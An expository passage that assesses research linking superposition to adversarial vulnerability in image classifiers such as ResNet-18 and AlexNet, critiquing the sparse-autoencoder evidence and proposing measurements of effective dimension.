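Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training toy networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. This adversarial training made the networks harder to attack and reduced the number of features they stored. In the example they examined, the ordinary network had twice as much interference on average as the adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to differences in how the features are arranged.

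For networks trained on ImageNet, the experiments could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because no one can count a real network's features or set how many it stores. The experiments used four ResNet-18s, one trained normally and three trained against perturbations with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. Sparse autoencoders trained on the networks' layers provided an indirect measure of superposition. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs a layer's values for each image as a sum of only a few of them, here 8, 16 or 32. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks.

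Gorton and Lewis infer that adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks too, and write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the autoencoder's reconstruction error. But the error depends on how many features are active at once as well as on how much they overlap, so it can fall without any change in superposition. For example, if a layer has 512 perpendicular features, all active on every photograph, none of them overlap, yet an autoencoder limited to 8 directions per image reconstructs the layer badly. If training then reduces the number of active features to 8 per image, the error can fall to almost zero, although the features never interfered.

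Such a change is plausible because each filter in AlexNet-R responds to fewer concepts than a filter in the ordinary AlexNet. The ResNet-18 result therefore fits the superposition account and the account of Ilyas and colleagues about equally well.

The description of the networks is also inconsistent. Gorton and Lewis say the four stages range in width from 256 to 2,048 values, whereas Stevinson and colleagues say the final representation has 512 values in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. The difference matters for a claim about features per dimension, because that ratio depends on the width.

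In another test, adversarial images activated more of the autoencoder's directions than ordinary ones. In the last stage, the average number of active directions rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step gradient-sign attack. Interference should produce such an increase, but it could also occur because the autoencoder has to reconstruct unfamiliar values from directions it learned for familiar ones. Not all attacks leave such traces, since Sabour and colleagues' adversarial images gave CaffeNet internal values that looked like those of ordinary photographs.

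### AlexNet's 4,096 dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate how common superposition is with ResNet-18, which reads ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 values. Directions for that many classes can't all be perpendicular. For k directions in m dimensions, with k larger than m, the average squared cosine between two of them is at least:

(k − m) / (m(k − 1))

For ResNet-18 this is about 0.00095, so a typical cosine has a magnitude of at least 0.03. Each overlap is small, but an attack can use the overlaps with hundreds of classes at once.

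AlexNet reads the same 1,000 classes from 4,096 values, so its class directions could all be perpendicular, and the formula sets no minimum overlap between them. If having too many classes for the last layer were the main cause of vulnerability, AlexNet should be much harder to fool than ResNet-18. AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 networks that Su and colleagues tested, but a change of one or two grey levels still fools it on most photographs.

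Interference could also arise in AlexNet if its 4,096 values don't vary independently. If nearly all their variation lay along 200 directions, the typical cosine between two classes would be at least 0.06, twice the minimum for ResNet-18. Training may also leave class directions overlapping even when there are enough dimensions to avoid it. Vision transformers with 100 dimensions for CIFAR-100's 100 classes still had an average absolute cosine of 0.06. Classes that look alike tend to overlap most, as "cat" and "dog" do in CIFAR-10, so ImageNet's dozens of dog breeds may overlap in AlexNet.

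AlexNet may also represent far more features than it has classes. To tell 1,000 categories apart, it probably needs features for things such as ears, wheels and fur patterns, and its earlier layers have to fit these into a few hundred filters. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the fifth convolutional layer is crowded. They removed the fully connected layers from an AlexNet trained on scenes and tripled the number of filters in the fifth layer from 256 to 768. Accuracy hardly changed, but the layer had detectors for many more concepts. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more. One explanation is that with 256 filters, several concepts had to share a filter. Attacking both the 256-filter and wider versions with the same method would show whether widening the layer makes the network harder to fool.

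Neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis measured superposition or effective dimension in AlexNet. Both measurements would be fairly easy for the last layer. A researcher could calculate the angles between the class directions from the layer's weights, and the effective dimension from the 4,096 values the layer receives for each of a few thousand photographs. The earlier layers are harder to measure because a researcher would first have to identify their features, but Sabour and colleagues' attack indicates that much of the weakness lies there.

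It is also uncertain whether separately trained copies of AlexNet would share an arrangement. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly across training runs. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on 14 million other photographs, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the shared arrangement reflects which classes a network tends to confuse. AlexNet misclassifies about 43% of ImageNet's validation photographs, so its confusions could well give different copies a common arrangement.

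Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whatever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and they expect that weakness to be mainly superposition in networks with too little capacity, and less so in others. AlexNet has four dimensions per class in its last hidden layer, so any shortage of capacity there would have to come from a low effective dimension, which researchers could measure.
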